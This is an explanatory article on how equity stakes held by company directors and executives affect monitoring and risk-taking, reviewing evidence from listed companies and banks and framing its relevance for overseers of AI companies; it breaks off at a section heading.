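# Director and executive equity ownership, corporate risk-taking, and what the evidence implies for AI company overseers

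## How an equity stake can change what an overseer decides

Most large companies pay their executives and directors partly in equity, meaning shares or rights whose value depends on the share price. Companies grant these equity stakes so that executives and directors will want what shareholders want, since both gain or lose money as the share price moves. But many board decisions are about risk, and the board is often the last body inside the company that can refuse. Should someone who can stop a risky decision own part of the company that gains from it?

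Suppose the directors of a chemical company must vote on delaying a new plant by a year for safety work, and everyone expects the share price to fall 10% if they do. A director with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 from the delay, while a director without shares would lose nothing. But the shareholding director could also lose the whole $2 million if the plant exploded and destroyed the company, so they have a financial incentive, which the other director lacks, to read the engineers' reports. Which effect is stronger is partly an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from ordinary listed companies and from banks before and during the 2008 financial crisis. That evidence is now relevant to AI companies, whose overseers range from large shareholders to people with no shares.

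### Who oversees a company, and what they earn

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs most large US companies, a board of directors manages the business or directs those who do, unless the company's charter gives those powers to someone else. In practice, the board appoints a chief executive and then monitors the results. Executives are overseers too, because they decide which risks the board hears about. Outside directors, who are not employees, do much of their detailed work in committees, such as an audit committee that checks the accounts and a compensation committee that sets executives' pay. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. At a few companies, including some AI developers, a separate body of trustees elects some or all of the directors.

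Executives receive most of their pay in equity. *Executive Compensation*, a survey of the research by Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017), reports that the median chief executive in the S&P 500 index of large US companies earned $10.1 million in 2014. Shares and options made up 60% of the average package, and salary made up 13%. Between 2000 and 2014, options fell from 49% of pay to 16%, while restricted stock (shares that the executive cannot yet sell) rose from 7% to 44%.

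Outside directors earn far less, but most of their pay is also equity. In the 2026 disclosures of the 100 largest US public companies, Vnuk, White and Jean-Louis, in *Director Compensation Is Up, But Not For Leadership Roles*, found median pay of $342,000 for an ordinary board seat, with an average of 65% in equity. Across the S&P 500, the medians are $105,000 in cash and $190,000 in shares, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026). Committee work adds little, since only 35% of the 100 companies pay audit committee members extra, typically $15,000, though most pay the committee's chair extra. Directors' shareholdings can become substantial, because 91% of these companies set a minimum that directors should own, most often five times the yearly cash fee, which is $525,000 in shares on a fee of $105,000.

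Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 500 Director Compensation Snapshot* (2025) reports that 9% of boards grant stock options to directors, down from 16% in 2015. Findings about how options affect executives may therefore not apply to the typical outside director, who holds shares instead. Trustees who elect directors have no standard pay package. The terms of the trust set their pay, and some are disinterested overseers, who have power over the company but no equity stake in it.

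### Shares, options and limited liability

A share entitles its owner to a fraction of what the company has left after paying everyone it owes. Restricted stock consists of shares that the holder cannot sell until they vest, meaning they become the holder's outright. A holder who leaves the company before then usually forfeits them. Vesting may depend on time served or on meeting a performance target.

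A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, K. If the market price, S, rises above K, the holder can buy the share at K and gain the difference, S − K. Otherwise, the holder lets the option lapse and the payoff is zero. Executive options commonly last ten years and vest after about two, terms that Core and Guay (2002) took as typical in *Estimating the Value of Employee Stock Option Portfolios and Their Sensitivities*.

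Vesting dates determine how long the holder has a financial reason to care about the share price. Edmans and colleagues report that in quarters when more of a chief executive's equity is due to vest, companies tend to cut research spending and slow the growth of capital spending, and they more often beat analysts' profit forecasts by a narrow margin. An overseer who must hold shares for ten years has a financial reason to worry about a hazard that will surface in five, while one who can sell next month has little reason to.

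Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. Under the Delaware Code, stockholders are not liable for the corporation's debts unless the charter provides otherwise or their own conduct makes them liable. Someone who paid $50 for a share can lose only $50, even if the company collapses owing billions to lenders and to people it has injured. Once the shares are worthless, shareholders lose nothing more from further damage. A share in a company close to bankruptcy therefore behaves rather like an option, and its holder can profit from gambles whose losses fall on creditors.

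A Delaware company's charter may excuse directors from paying damages to the company or its stockholders for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or deals that improperly benefit them. Under such a charter, an honest but inattentive director usually risks little more than embarrassment, the board seat and the value of any shares. Losses on those shares are then the main financial penalty for bad oversight, and they occur only when a failure lowers the share price.

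### Delta and vega

One of the two numbers researchers use to describe a person's equity stake is delta, the change in the person's wealth when the share price rises by 1%. One million shares at $50 are worth $50 million, so their delta is $500,000. An outside director who received about $220,000 in shares every year for eight years, kept them all and saw no change in the price would hold roughly $1.8 million, a delta of $18,000. That is small compared with an executive's delta, but a 30% fall in the price would still cost the director more than a year and a half of pay.

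The other number concerns the spread of outcomes. Suppose an option lets its holder buy a share at $50, and the share price will end at either $60 or $40 with equal chance. The option pays $10 or nothing, so $5 on average. If the price will instead end at $80 or $20, the option pays $30 or nothing, and the average triples to $15. The share averages $50 in both cases, so its owner gains nothing on average from the wider spread. The option holder does gain, because the option's payoff cannot fall below zero.

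Vega is the change in a person's wealth when the share price's volatility, the yearly standard deviation of its returns, rises by one percentage point. Studies normally set the vega of a share at zero. Guay (1999), in *The sensitivity of CEO wealth to equity risk*, found that options significantly raise the sensitivity of chief executives' wealth to risk and that ordinary shareholdings do not.

An option has both a delta and a vega, and both change as the share price moves. For example, an executive might hold one million ten-year options to buy shares at $50, with the share price at $50, volatility of 30%, an interest rate of 4% and no dividends. Under the Black–Scholes formula, the standard method of pricing options, their delta is about $407,000 and their vega about $422,000. If the share price doubled overnight, the delta would rise to about $948,000 and the vega would fall to about $336,000.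 Core and Guay plotted the same pattern for a typical executive option, which behaves almost like a share when it is deep in profit. Two executives with the same number of options can therefore have quite different incentives to take risks, and a study that only counts options will miss the difference.

Vega leaves out the incentive to take risk that plain shares give executives in an indebted company, and the incentive to avoid it that comes from pensions and deferred pay they would lose if the company failed. The measure in *Managerial Incentives to Increase Risk Provided by Debt, Stock, and Options* adds up the sensitivity of all these holdings to the company's volatility, and it explains managers' risk choices better than vega does.

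### Effort, appetite and caution

A stake may make its holder work harder. Reading a thick file of risk reports is dull, and a director on a flat fee earns the same for skimming it. Economists have disagreed about how much a stake helps. Edmans and colleagues calculated that the median S&P 500 chief executive in 2014 had holdings equivalent to 0.34% of the company, so wasting $1 million of company money on perks would cost the executive only $3,400. Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy drew attention to figures of this size in 1990 and thought the incentives weak. Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman answered in 1998 that a tiny percentage of a huge company is still a fortune, and that a typical swing in the share price changes a chief executive's wealth by millions. Jensen and Murphy's argument fits petty waste, while Hall and Liebman's fits big strategic bets. For the outside director with a delta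 of $18,000, even a big bet has little financial effect. A blunder that destroyed 1% of a $100 billion company would cost the shareholders $1 billion and that director $18,000.

A stake may also make its holder more willing to gamble. The effect is clearest with options, whose holder prefers the $80-or-$20 gamble to the $60-or-$40 one, but shares can have it too when the company is close to bankruptcy. This can suit some shareholders, because an investor with money in hundreds of companies cares little whether one of them does badly and may want its managers to take risks that the managers would rather avoid.

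An equity stake can make people avoid risk. The owner of a million shares at $50 loses $30 million if the price falls to $20, and may have nearly everything in that one company. Such a person can sensibly turn down a project that is profitable on average. Options can have the same effect because their delta ties the holder's wealth more tightly to the share price, and a holder who dislikes risk may respond by making the company less risky. Armstrong, Larcker, Ormazabal and Taylor (2013) distinguished these incentives in a study of why managers misreport their accounts. When misreporting raises both the share price and its riskiness, delta has a reward effect that encourages misreporting and a risk effect that discourages it, while vega, the sensitivity of the manager's wealth to the share price's volatility, only encourages it.

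Theory alone does not settle whether owners take more or less risk. The answer depends on the kind of stake, how much of the holder's wealth it represents, and how near the company is to failure.

### How researchers measure risk

The easiest measure of risk-taking to obtain is the volatility of the share price, but it counts a lucky surge as much as a slump. Other studies look at companies' choices. For example, *Managerial incentives and risk-taking* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2006) examined research spending and leverage, which is how much a company borrows relative to what it owns or is worth. Studies of banks often use distance from default. A bank with assets of $100 billion, debts of $90 billion and asset values that typically swing by $5 billion a year has a distance from default of about two, because a loss of two typical swings would wipe out its owners. Still other studies record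 which companies failed, or how far their shares fell in a crisis. Failures are rare, though, and a loss in a crisis may reflect bad luck as well as bad judgement.

None of these measures captures external harm, meaning damage to people who neither own the company nor lend to it, and whom it does not fully compensate. A company can poison a river for years while its share price stays steady and its debt stays low. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) studies a US Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*, that made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up toxic sites left by an insolvent subsidiary. Shares of the parent companies with the most to gain rose by about 1% around the court's hearing, which counts as good news by the measures finance researchers normally use. But over the five years after the ruling, the affected plants released 5–9% more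 toxic waste into the ground than comparable plants did.

### Telling cause from correlation

Suppose a researcher finds that companies whose executives own more equity also take more risk. The stakes may have caused the risk. But risky companies may also choose to grant larger stakes, and successful ones enlarge every stake automatically as the share price climbs. This is the selection problem. Coles and colleagues found influence in both directions: higher vega led to riskier policies, and riskier policies led boards to grant pay with more vega and less delta. Boards also react to danger from outside. After an unexpected rise in the risk of very large losses, they reduced managers' exposure to the share price, as Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013) found in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*. Hidden traits, such as an executive's boldness, do further damage. In the simplest case,

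estimated effect = true effect + (γ × φ),

where γ is the effect of the hidden trait on risk and φ is the amount by which the trait rises with the size of the stake. If stakes truly lower risk by 1 unit, but bold executives collect larger stakes and the product of γ and φ is 3, the study will report that stakes raise risk by 2. Roberts and Whited (2011), in *Endogeneity in Empirical Corporate Finance*, warn that biases of this kind can be severe enough to reverse a finding, and that no statistical test can prove them absent.

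The best remedy is a natural experiment, an outside event that alters incentives for some people and not for comparable others. The Bestfoods ruling was one. Courts in some parts of the United States had been holding parent companies liable on broad grounds, while courts elsewhere already applied a narrow rule, so the ruling changed the law for only some plants. Events that affect everyone are much less useful. When a new accounting rule made US companies count unvested options as an expense from 2005 or 2006, the use of options fell across the economy, and a before-and-after comparison could not separate the rule's effect from that of everything else that changed in those years. Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner found a way round this, which Edmans and colleagues describe. Some companies let their executives' options vest early to escape the expense, and the deadline for doing so depended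 on when their financial year happened to end. Early vesting led to cuts in research and capital spending, and share prices rose at first and then fell. Designs this good are scarce. Atanasov and Black (2015), in *Shock-Based Causal Inference in Corporate Finance and Accounting Research*, identified 863 empirical studies of corporate governance published between 2001 and 2011, and only 75 of them used an outside shock. They still count a careful correlation as a clue to causation, and sometimes a strong one.

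## The view that owners on the board monitor better

The argument for giving overseers equity began with managers and waste. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling compared a manager who owns a whole company with one who has sold most of it to outside investors. The sole owner pays the full cost of a needless company jet, while a part-owner pays only a fraction of it and still has the use of the whole jet. If the jet is worth B to the manager personally and costs the company C, a manager who owns a fraction α of the shares gains from buying it whenever

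B > α × C.

Suppose the jet costs $10 million and the manager would pay $1 million for the convenience. The manager gains from having the company buy it only with a stake below 10%. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, apply the same reasoning to managers who work too little, and to those who pursue higher sales or acquisitions because they want to run a bigger company.

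### Why outside directors stay quiet

Outside directors do not usually use the company jet, but they can let the chief executive buy one. Bhagat and Tookes (2011), in *Voluntary and mandatory skin in the game*, trace this problem to a change that Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described in 1932. Professional managers who owned few shares had taken control of large companies and filled the boards with themselves and their associates. Directors chosen this way tend to be loyal to whoever appointed them. A cash fee may make the problem worse, because a director who wants to keep receiving it has a reason not to annoy the managers who influence reappointment. Morck and colleagues add that monitoring executives takes time and effort, and that a director who objects may lose the seat.

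A hypothetical director earns $300,000 a year, expects to serve three more years and is considering an attempt to replace a failing chief executive. The attempt has an even chance of success. If it fails, the director loses the seat and $900,000 in fees, so the attempt costs $450,000 on average. If it succeeds, the share price rises by 20%. A director with no shares gains nothing from success and is better off financially staying quiet. The attempt is profitable on average only for a director with more than $4.5 million in shares, since half of 20% of $4.5 million is $450,000. The long-serving director described earlier, with $1.8 million in shares, would still lose money on average by speaking up. Real directors also care about their duties and reputations, and some would act anyway. Supporters argue that a large enough stake gives directors a financial reason to do their duty.

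Their remedy is to make outside directors owners. *Better Boards*, an article in the business magazine *Chief Executive*, cites research linking outside directors' holdings to faster restructuring of troubled companies, prompt dismissal of poorly performing chief executives, restraint in chief executives' pay, and resistance to greenmail (paying a hostile bidder to go away).

Whether a board dismisses a failing chief executive is probably the most direct test of the argument, because a board loyal to the executive will delay. Bhagat, Carey and Elson (1999), in *Director ownership, corporate performance, and management turnover*, studied directors' stakes and changes of management using US data from 1992 to 1996. Bhagat and Bolton (2008) returned to the question and found, as Bhagat and Tookes report, that directors who own more stock in dollar terms are more likely to replace the chief executive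 of a company that is doing badly. This evidence is useful because it concerns boards' actions, whereas profits and share prices also reflect luck. But directors with large holdings may be founders, or investors with many votes. They may dismiss failing executives more often because they have the power to, not because their financial stake makes them monitor more closely.

### The board's percentage and the company's value

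Morck and colleagues tested whether board ownership affects what investors will pay for a company. For 371 of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies) in 1980, they compared the percentage of shares the board owned with Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's shares and debt divided by the cost of replacing its plant and inventories. The average Q was 0.85. Boards owned 10.6% of their companies on average, but the median was about 3.4%, because a few boards owned very large stakes.

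They found that Q rose, fell and then rose again as board ownership increased. After they allowed for industry, size, debt, research and advertising, each extra percentage point of ownership up to 5% went with a Q that was 0.062 higher. A company whose board owned 5% therefore had a Q about 0.31 higher than one whose board owned almost nothing. For a company with $2 billion of physical assets, that is about $620 million of extra value. Between 5% and 25%, each point went with a Q that was 0.016 lower, so the gain had disappeared by 25%. Beyond that, Q rose by 0.008 a point.

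Morck and colleagues explain this pattern by two opposing effects. A larger stake always gives its holder more reason to raise the company's value, but it also tends to come with entrenchment, meaning that the people in charge become hard to remove because of their votes, long service or status as founders. In their account, entrenchment grows fastest between 5% and 25% ownership. A board that owns 25% is already about as hard to remove as it can be, so above that level only the incentive keeps growing. They cite earlier work that found no hostile takeover of a company whose insiders owned more than 30%.

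They also separated the holdings of the two top officers from those of the rest of the board, who were mostly outside directors. Both groups showed the same pattern. For the rest of the board, each additional percentage point of ownership, up to 5%, was associated with a Q 0.043 higher, though this estimate was less certain. They took this as a sign that outside directors respond to financial incentives much as executives do and can also become entrenched.

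Morck and colleagues admit that the theoretical case for putting the turning points at 5% and 25% is not very strong. They chose those points mainly because they fitted the data best. The rise and fall still became a well-known result in corporate finance, according to Fabisik, Fahlenbrach and colleagues. But in 1990 John McConnell and Henri Servaes used a larger sample and found that value kept rising until insiders owned between 40% and 50%. *Insider ownership and firm value*, which replicates four influential papers including these two, reports no consensus on the shape of the relationship and finds that the shape varies with the kind of company in the sample.

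The 1980 data also leave out any director who held less than 0.2% of the company. In a company worth $100 billion, 0.2% is $200 million, so almost every outside director of such a company today would count as owning nothing. Morck and colleagues' findings therefore mostly concern founders, their families and large investors who sit on boards. They provide little evidence about a director with $1.8 million in shares.

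### Dollars instead of percentages

Later work dealt with this by measuring holdings in dollars, on the ground that directors think about how much money they could lose rather than what fraction of the company they own. Bhagat and Bolton, in *Corporate governance and firm performance* (2019), followed about 1,500 large, medium and small US companies from 1998 to 2016, a total of 14,926 company-years. For each board they used the holding of the median director, whose vote could decide a close question. The median director held about $1.7 million, while the average holding was over $30 million, usually inflated by one very large owner.

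They then sorted the companies into quarters by that holding and compared their return on assets (operating income divided by total assets) over the next two years with their industry norms.

| Companies, by median director's holding | Average holding in the group | Return on assets over the next two years, against the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | $219,000 | −0.87% |
| Second quarter | $813,000 | −0.35% |
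| Third quarter | $2,030,000 | +0.41% |
| Highest quarter | $5,349,000 | +0.86% |

The gap between the top and bottom quarters is 1.73 percentage points, and the sample's average return on assets was 12.8%. Holding other company characteristics constant, Bhagat and Bolton estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in directors' holdings is associated with a 2.0% increase in later return on assets. The link was positive in all four periods they examined and strongest in 2007–2009. They report a similar link for bank directors.

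Few other measures of good governance have been linked to company performance as consistently as director ownership. Bhagat and Bolton (2013), in *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance*, compared the years before and after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the US law that followed the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. Companies with more independent boards performed worse before 2002 and better afterwards. Larger director shareholdings were associated with better performance in both periods, even though the median director's holding was 45% larger in the later one.

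The results are weaker when performance is measured by the stock market. In the 2019 paper, Bhagat and Bolton found no link between directors' holdings and later share returns, and only a weak and inconsistent one with Tobin's Q. They suggest that investors may have expected the benefit, so that the share price already included it and later returns were ordinary. This plausibly explains the returns but not the result for Tobin's Q, because a benefit already included in the share price should make Q higher.

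Measuring directors' holdings in dollars also brings back part of the selection problem that percentages avoid. News of a promising product raises the dollar value of every director's shares a year or two before the profits arrive. Holdings would then predict profits even if the directors did no monitoring, and Bhagat and Bolton did not control for the company's own recent share returns.

### A worldwide analysis from 2026

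Victoria Tellez and Jonathan Ponder make the largest recent claims in *Board Equity Ownership and Its Impact on Corporate Performance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Tellez is research director at FCLTGlobal, which promotes long-term investing, and Ponder works at the MSCI Institute, part of a company that sells indexes and data to investors. They studied 2,137 companies around the world from 2020 to 2025. They report that the total return to shareholders over the five years was 35 to 40 percentage points higher where independent directors' ownership rose by an average of 5% a year, and 9.7% lower where independent directors reduced their holdings.

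Both organisations have some interest in the answer. FCLTGlobal had already published a case for paying chief executives in shares they must hold for a long time, and the new paper recommends much the same for directors. MSCI supplied the data, and its business benefits when investors want to know more about boards. This is a reason to look closely at how Tellez and Ponder arrived at their figures, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

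The study measured the change in ownership and the return to shareholders over the same five years, so its figures cannot show which came first. Directors may buy shares, or keep the ones they receive as pay, because the company is thriving. A profitable company may also buy back its own shares, which raises the percentage owned by everyone who does not sell. The sample contains only companies that stayed in MSCI's world index throughout, so it excludes any that collapsed or became too small for it. The headline result is for a 5% yearly increase in independent directors' holdings, but the largest average yearly increase at any company in the sample was 4.38%, so the result extends a straight line beyond the data.

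Tellez and Ponder note under each of their charts that correlation does not imply causation, but they write in their summary that a 1% increase in ownership "led to" a rise of about 8% in returns. Their result for directors who cut their holdings, which they describe as a test of direction, is the same correlation. It does not show which way causation runs, because directors who expect trouble have good reason to sell.

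Their advice does not depend on these numbers, and it fits the theory well. Drawing partly on interviews, they warn that a small or easily sold stake will do little. They suggest that directors hold shares for at least five years, and in some cases for a time after leaving the board. They also accept that a director with too much wealth in one company may become too cautious.

### Does ownership follow from the company's circumstances?

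Harold Demsetz raised a more general objection in 1983 and developed it with Kenneth Lehn in 1985. Companies differ in how much they need concentrated ownership. When a company's results vary widely, outsiders struggle to tell bad management from bad luck, so it helps to have a large shareholder monitoring the managers. A steadier company can do well with thousands of small shareholders, who benefit from spreading their risks. If every company already has the ownership that suits it, companies with large shareholders should not outperform the rest, and any correlation between ownership and performance must come from something else. Demsetz and Lehn looked for a link between profit rates and the holdings of large shareholders and found none.

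Morck and colleagues answered that Demsetz and Lehn had fitted a straight line to a relation that bends. With a straight line, they too found no relation in their own data. When they let the line bend at 5% and 25% ownership, they found that companies whose boards owned 5% had profit rates 1.6 percentage points higher than companies whose boards owned almost nothing, against an average profit rate of 5.5%. They also pointed out that Demsetz and Lehn had counted large shareholders without board seats, who may be drawn to badly run companies in the hope of replacing the management. These points explain the missing correlation but don't refute Demsetz and Lehn's theory, because a relation that bends may be just as spurious as a straight one.

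Charles Himmelberg, Glenn Hubbard and Darius Palia extended the objection in 1999, finding that lasting differences between companies, which researchers cannot observe directly, account for much of the variation in how much managers own. A software company, for example, may have a high Q because its value lies in ideas rather than machinery. Ideas are also harder to supervise than machinery, so its managers may need larger stakes. Ownership and Q would then rise together across companies without either causing the other. Himmelberg and his co-authors concluded that these hidden differences produce a spurious correlation between ownership and performance.

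Morck and colleagues considered whether Q rises with ownership because managers own more of young, fast-growing companies, which have a high Q anyway. When they allowed for growth, the rise in Q per point of ownership up to 5% was still 0.050, down from 0.062. They also considered whether managers can afford large percentages only of companies that investors value poorly. That might explain why Q falls between 5% and 25%, but not why it rises before that.

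Another reply is to compare each company with itself over time, which removes the influence of any hidden trait that stays the same. Bhagat and Bolton did this in some of their estimates and still found a positive link. However, the method does not help with traits that change, such as having a good product on the way. It can also miss a real effect where stakes barely change from year to year.

Bhagat and Bolton tried two further remedies. First, they predicted each board's shareholdings from the proportion of its directors who were serving chief executives, and found that higher predicted holdings went with higher profits. But this method works only if serving chief executives affect profits solely through the board's shareholdings, which is hard to believe when they were probably invited onto the board for their advice. Second, they kept only the years in which the company's own chief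 executive had not traded its shares for two years, reasoning that an executive who expected unusual results would have bought or sold. The link was slightly stronger in those years. This is some evidence against the idea that insiders' expectations explain the whole link, but an executive who expects good news may just hold on to the shares, and a chief executive's decision not to trade shows little about what the directors thought.

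*Governance and Performance Revisited*, a study of companies on the Oslo Stock Exchange, first estimated one equation at a time and found that insider ownership mattered more for performance than any other feature of governance. When it used systems of equations that allowed governance and performance to affect each other, several of its significant results changed sign or disappeared.

### Shares that directors choose to hold and shares they must hold

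Rules that require directors to own shares can help address the problem, because a director who buys to satisfy a rule is not acting on a hunch about the company. Bhagat and Tookes collected these rules by hand from the filings of S&P 500 companies, 463 of them for 2003 and 481 for 2005. About 35% of the companies had such a rule in 2003, and 62% had one in 2005. For instance, 3M gave directors three years to acquire shares worth twice their yearly fee, and Aetna required $400,000 in shares within five years.

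Bhagat and Tookes estimated the effects of directors' actual and required holdings together, so the estimate for actual holdings reflects what directors held beyond the requirement. An increase of one standard deviation in these voluntary holdings was associated with a return on assets 0.72 percentage points higher the following year, about 5% of the average return. Required holdings had no statistically significant relationship with performance.

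Bhagat and Tookes read this as support for the incentive. If each company sets its requirement at the level that is best for it, high where managers are hard to monitor and low where they are not, then companies with high requirements should do no better than those with low ones. Performance would differ only when directors hold more than the rule requires. Larger companies and those with more takeover defences were more likely to have a requirement, which supports this reading because outside pressure on managers is likely to be weakest there. But boards write these rules for their own members, and Bhagat and Tookes have to assume that they do so in the shareholders' interest.

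One would expect the same results even if stakes had no effect on monitoring. Directors who think the company will do well keep their shares and buy more, and they are often right because they see the plans and budgets before anyone else. Their voluntary holdings would predict profits for that reason alone. Required holdings don't reflect what directors expect, so they would not predict profits.

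Another possibility is that the rules changed very little. The median director in the sample held shares worth about 25 times the yearly cash fee, and the most common kind of rule typically required three times the fee. Most directors would have met that without buying any shares. The requirements did not help explain how much directors owned in 2003, and helped only weakly in 2005. If hardly any directors had to buy shares, the absence of an effect is poor evidence that forced purchases fail.

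A natural experiment would be a better test, but the data are two snapshots of rules that companies chose for themselves. The evidence is best for shares that directors hold voluntarily, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to improve a board by requiring ownership. Directors may also hold such shares because they are privately optimistic about the company.

All of these studies judge a board by profits, share prices and other measures of what it does for shareholders, and none counts external harm. Morck and colleagues list employees' welfare, along with perks and empire-building, among the goals that managers may pursue at the owners' expense. By these measures, a director who stopped a profitable but dangerous product would look like a bad monitor, unless the danger later cost the company money.

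## The view that equity rewards risks other people pay for

A board can monitor managers diligently on the shareholders' behalf and still approve a gamble that destroys value, because shareholders keep the gains while lenders absorb part of the losses. Economists call this risk-shifting, and it can happen without fraud or carelessness in any company with limited liability and borrowed money.

### How a bad gamble can be good for shareholders

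Suppose a bank owes $90 billion to its depositors and other lenders. A safe plan would leave it with $102 billion in assets, while a gamble would leave it with either $120 billion or $80 billion, each equally likely. The bank must pay its lenders first, and the owners keep whatever remains.

| $ billion | Safe plan | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 102 | 120 | 80 | 100 |
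| Owners receive | 12 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Lenders receive | 90 | 90 | 80 | 85 |

The gamble loses $2 billion on average. But the shareholders gain $3 billion from it and the lenders lose $5 billion, so a director who cares only about the shareholders will vote for it.

If a company's assets are worth A and its debt is D, the owners receive A − D when A is larger than D, and otherwise nothing. The shares therefore pay off like an option to buy the assets at a fixed price equal to the debt, and like an option, they can gain value from a wider spread of outcomes. In this example, the owners gain more from the wider spread than they lose from the $2 billion of waste.

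The result depends on how much the bank owes. With debts of $80 billion, the owners would receive $22 billion from the safe plan and an average of $20 billion from the gamble, so they would choose the safe plan. They would prefer the gamble if debts exceeded $84 billion. Any company with debt has this problem to some degree, but it is worst in banks, which fund most of their assets with borrowed money.

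### Why depositors do not charge for the risk

Lenders who expect the gamble can protect themselves. If they need $90 billion back on average, and expect to recover only $80 billion when the gamble fails, they will demand $100 billion when it succeeds. The owners would then receive $20 billion or nothing, an average of $10 billion, which is less than the $12 billion they could have had by borrowing cheaply and sticking to the safe plan. The owners bear the whole $2 billion of waste, so they have a good reason to promise lenders in the loan contract not to gamble.

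Insured depositors have no reason to demand such a promise. The US deposit insurer covers each depositor for up to $250,000 at each bank, and a depositor within that limit gets the money back whichever plan the bank chooses. If insurance covered the whole $90 billion and the bank gambled, the insurer would pay out $10 billion half the time. That is an average subsidy of $5 billion, which the bank receives only if it gambles. *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005) starts from Robert Merton's 1977 model, which treats this guarantee as an option to hand a failed bank's assets to the insurer, which then pays the bank's debts.

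An insurer could remove the subsidy by charging each bank for the risk it takes, but American banks long paid a fixed rate. A 1991 law introduced premiums that varied with risk, but Furlong and Kwan note that problems in measuring banks' capital and risk greatly weakened the reform. *On the Valuation of Deposit Institutions* treats an underpriced guarantee as capital the government has put into the bank, and this capital grows as the owners' own money shrinks or the bank's assets become riskier.

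Some historical evidence supports this account. The Heritage Foundation's *Stealing Deposits* summarises research on US banks in the early twentieth century, when only some had deposit insurance. Depositors examined the soundness of uninsured banks closely but seemingly ignored it at insured ones. The insured banks drew deposits away from their rivals, made more loans and kept smaller reserves. A more recent test uses the October 2008 rise in the US insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000, which greatly increased insured deposits at some banks and barely changed them at others. Lambert, Noth and Schüwer (2013) report in *How do insured deposits affect bank risk?* that the affected banks with high capital did not become riskier. This fits the arithmetic above, in which owners with enough of their own money at stake choose the safe plan even when nobody charges them for risk.

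Large bondholders have no formal insurance and more reason than small depositors to investigate a bank. But they too can expect help if the bank is big enough. In the 2008 crisis, the US government put new capital into many banks and ranked its own claim behind the bondholders', so taxpayers stood to lose money before the bondholders did.

### Bebchuk and Spamann on bankers' pay

After the crisis, many reformers wanted to pay bankers in shares that they could not sell for years. They objected that executives had collected bonuses on profits that later vanished. Bebchuk and Spamann (2009), in *Regulating Bankers' Pay*, accepted that complaint but argued that paying executives this way would align them more closely with shareholders, who themselves benefited when the bank took too much risk.

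Their example is a bank with $100 of assets and $90 of deposits. Bondholders supply another $4, and the remaining $6 belongs to a holding company, a parent whose main asset is the bank. The holding company has borrowed $2, so its shareholders have only $4 at stake. They lose nothing more once the bank's losses pass $4, but they keep every dollar of gain.

*Compensation Structure and Systemic Risk*, Bebchuk's (2009) testimony before Congress, includes the full paper as an attachment. The paper measures how far this distorts decisions, using a gamble with an even chance of losing $20 or gaining some amount X. The gamble loses money on average whenever X is below $20. Shareholders who had supplied all $10 of the bank's capital would accept it for any X above $10. By the same arithmetic, the holding company's shareholders would accept it for any X above $4. An executive with options to buy the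 holding company's shares at today's price would accept it for any X above about $1.33, even if investors expected the gamble and had already marked the shares down.

A holding company with other businesses can make matters worse. In another of the paper's examples, the parent also owns an investment fund, whose losses in a bad market would wipe out the parent's shareholders. The shareholders then have no financial reason to care how much the bank loses in the same market. They would risk the whole bank for a penny of extra profit in good times, provided the bank lost money only when the fund had already failed.

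Real banks had similarly thin layers of equity. At the end of 2006 Citigroup's core capital was 5.2% of its assets. Its chief executive, Chuck Prince, held 1.6 million shares, worth about $89 million, and more than 1.1 million options. Bebchuk and Spamann infer that Prince stood to gain more from a large rise in the value of Citigroup's assets than to lose from an equally large fall.

In 2009 Congress and the US Treasury pressed rescued banks to pay bonuses in restricted stock and to give shareholders an advisory vote on pay. Bebchuk and Spamann thought both measures could backfire, since the government had become a lender and guarantor whose interests differed from the shareholders'. They extended the criticism to boards in the version of their paper published the following year, *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (Bebchuk and Spamann 2010). More independent directors and closer oversight can stop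 risks that hurt shareholders, but cannot be expected to stop those that help shareholders and hurt everyone else. On this view, the better monitoring that supporters of director ownership hope for could make a bank more dangerous.

They proposed instead tying pay to a fixed percentage of the combined value of the bank's ordinary shares and the securities that rank ahead of them, including preferred shares and bonds. An executive paid 0.1% of the combined value of the shares and debts in the first example would receive $102 million under the safe plan and an average of $100 million under the gamble, and so would choose the safe plan. This measure excludes deposits, so Bebchuk also suggested adjusting pay as the expected cost of a government bailout rose or fell.

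Several bank chiefs lost fortunes in the crisis, but gambling could still have been in their interest, because a bet can be worth making and still lose. Bebchuk and Spamann give the example of a roulette wheel that pays four times the stake on black. A sensible person might bet heavily on it and lose everything. The executives' losses are therefore consistent with the theory, but this doesn't show that the theory explains what they did. Bebchuk and Spamann concede that an analysis of incentives cannot establish whether any given executive acted on them.

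### Banks controlled by shareholders

If shareholders want more risk than managers do, banks that shareholders control should be riskier, especially when regulators allow them more freedom. Saunders, Strock and Travlos (1990) tested this in *Ownership Structure, Deregulation, and Bank Risk Taking* by comparing US banks controlled by shareholders with those controlled by managers, who typically held few shares. The shareholder-controlled banks took significantly more risk during the relative deregulation of 1979–82.

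This is evidence that owners and salaried managers wanted different things, and that equity moved a bank towards what the owners wanted. But the banks also differed in other ways. Shareholders may have kept control of banks in places where lending was risky and profitable, in which case location would explain both the ownership and the risk.

Savings banks offer a sharper contrast because some had shareholders and others were mutuals, which have no stock. *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on the Risk Taking Behavior* covers both kinds of savings bank chartered by New York State, from 1986 to 1991. It found strong support for the prediction that those with shareholders would borrow more, grow faster and take more credit risk. Closer supervision appears to have restrained these banks after 1988. However, mutuals chose whether to convert to share ownership, and ambitious ones were probably more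 likely to do so.

### A profitable future to lose

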